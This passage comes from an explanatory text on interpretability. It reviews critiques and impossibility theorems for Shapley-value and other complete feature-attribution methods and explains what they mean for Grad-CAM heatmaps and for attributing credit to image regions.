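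Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) make a broader criticism in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They argue that the available fixes for the mathematical problems add complexity, such as the need for causal reasoning. They also find that Shapley explanations poorly match established accounts of what people expect from an explanation. It isn't obvious how a doctor would use a share of a total, averaged over all coalitions, to decide what to check on a scan, or how a developer would use it to decide what to change in the training data.

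Kumar and colleagues allow that Shapley values have a clear interpretation in some narrow settings. CAM's position values seem to qualify when the head is affine, because each one equals the drop in the logit when that position is removed from the head's input, though few users would think to ask about that drop.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) presents functions for which even exact Shapley values mislead. An irrelevant feature can get more credit than a relevant one, and a relevant feature can get zero. Roughly, a feature counts as relevant here if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction.

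In the earlier DD-CAM example, channel 2 earned credit although the prediction didn't need it. A defender of the Shapley value can fairly reply that it was never meant to measure necessity, but then "importance" is a poor name for it. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge several such critiques and say that their goal is to compute the values exactly, not to defend the axioms.

### Impossibility results

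The most general objection comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorems cover methods with two properties. A complete method satisfies the efficiency axiom, with the average prediction under the baseline as the payoff for the empty coalition:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

When features don't interact, a linear method gives each one the credit it would get if its own part of the function were the whole function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

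The user sees only the credits and must decide between two possibilities, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output. Someone who always answers "raise" is right for every model whose output would rise and wrong for every model whose output would fall. A coin toss is right half the time for either kind of model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for rich enough classes of models, no rule based on the credits can guarantee better results than such guessing.

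Even for a function of one feature, the feature's credit doesn't determine how the output responds to a further change. Suppose the feature goes from a baseline of 0 to 1, and the output goes from 0 to 2. Completeness then requires a credit of 2. But the function may have risen steadily to 2 and still be rising, or it may have climbed to 3 and now be falling. A small further increase in the feature would raise the output in the first case and lower it in the second. Similarly, the credit can be zero while the output is changing steeply, because a function can return to its baseline value without being flat there.

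The proof assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the small neighbourhood being asked about, as a black image normally does. It also assumes that the class of models contains enough piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks of reasonable size do. Linear models do not meet the second assumption, and most attribution methods describe them correctly. The proof therefore does not apply to an affine head in the position game. If all the activations at one position rise by 10%, the logit changes by exactly 10% of that position's credit.

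The theorem doesn't directly apply when a Grad-CAM heatmap is read as credits for pixels, because those credits aren't complete. But it does mean that a user who replaced Grad-CAM with exact Shapley values for image regions couldn't infer from them how the score responds to a small change in the picture.

The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every model in the class, including contrived ones, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average over a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. Complete and linear methods were often less reliable than the plain gradient. Shapley values explain the difference from a baseline and seem not to have been meant to predict the effect of small changes, but people do use them that way. One clinical study that the paper cites took values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect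 on the trial's result.

Another response is to give credit to groups of features instead of single features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls it unsurprising that one number per feature can't describe a highly nonlinear model. It proves its own impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, then shows that crediting groups can avoid the problem. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so this favours regions over single pixels, but someone still has to choose the regions.

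*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when equally good models use correlated features differently. For example, if one trained network relies on a dog's left ear and another on the right, a ranking of the two ears that stays the same for both networks must be wrong about at least one of them.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a question and then running the model many times to answer it. For example, to test whether a classifier depends on a watermark in the corner of an X-ray, a user can alter the watermark in several realistic ways and record the scores. The user can still use Grad-CAM to choose which corner to try first.
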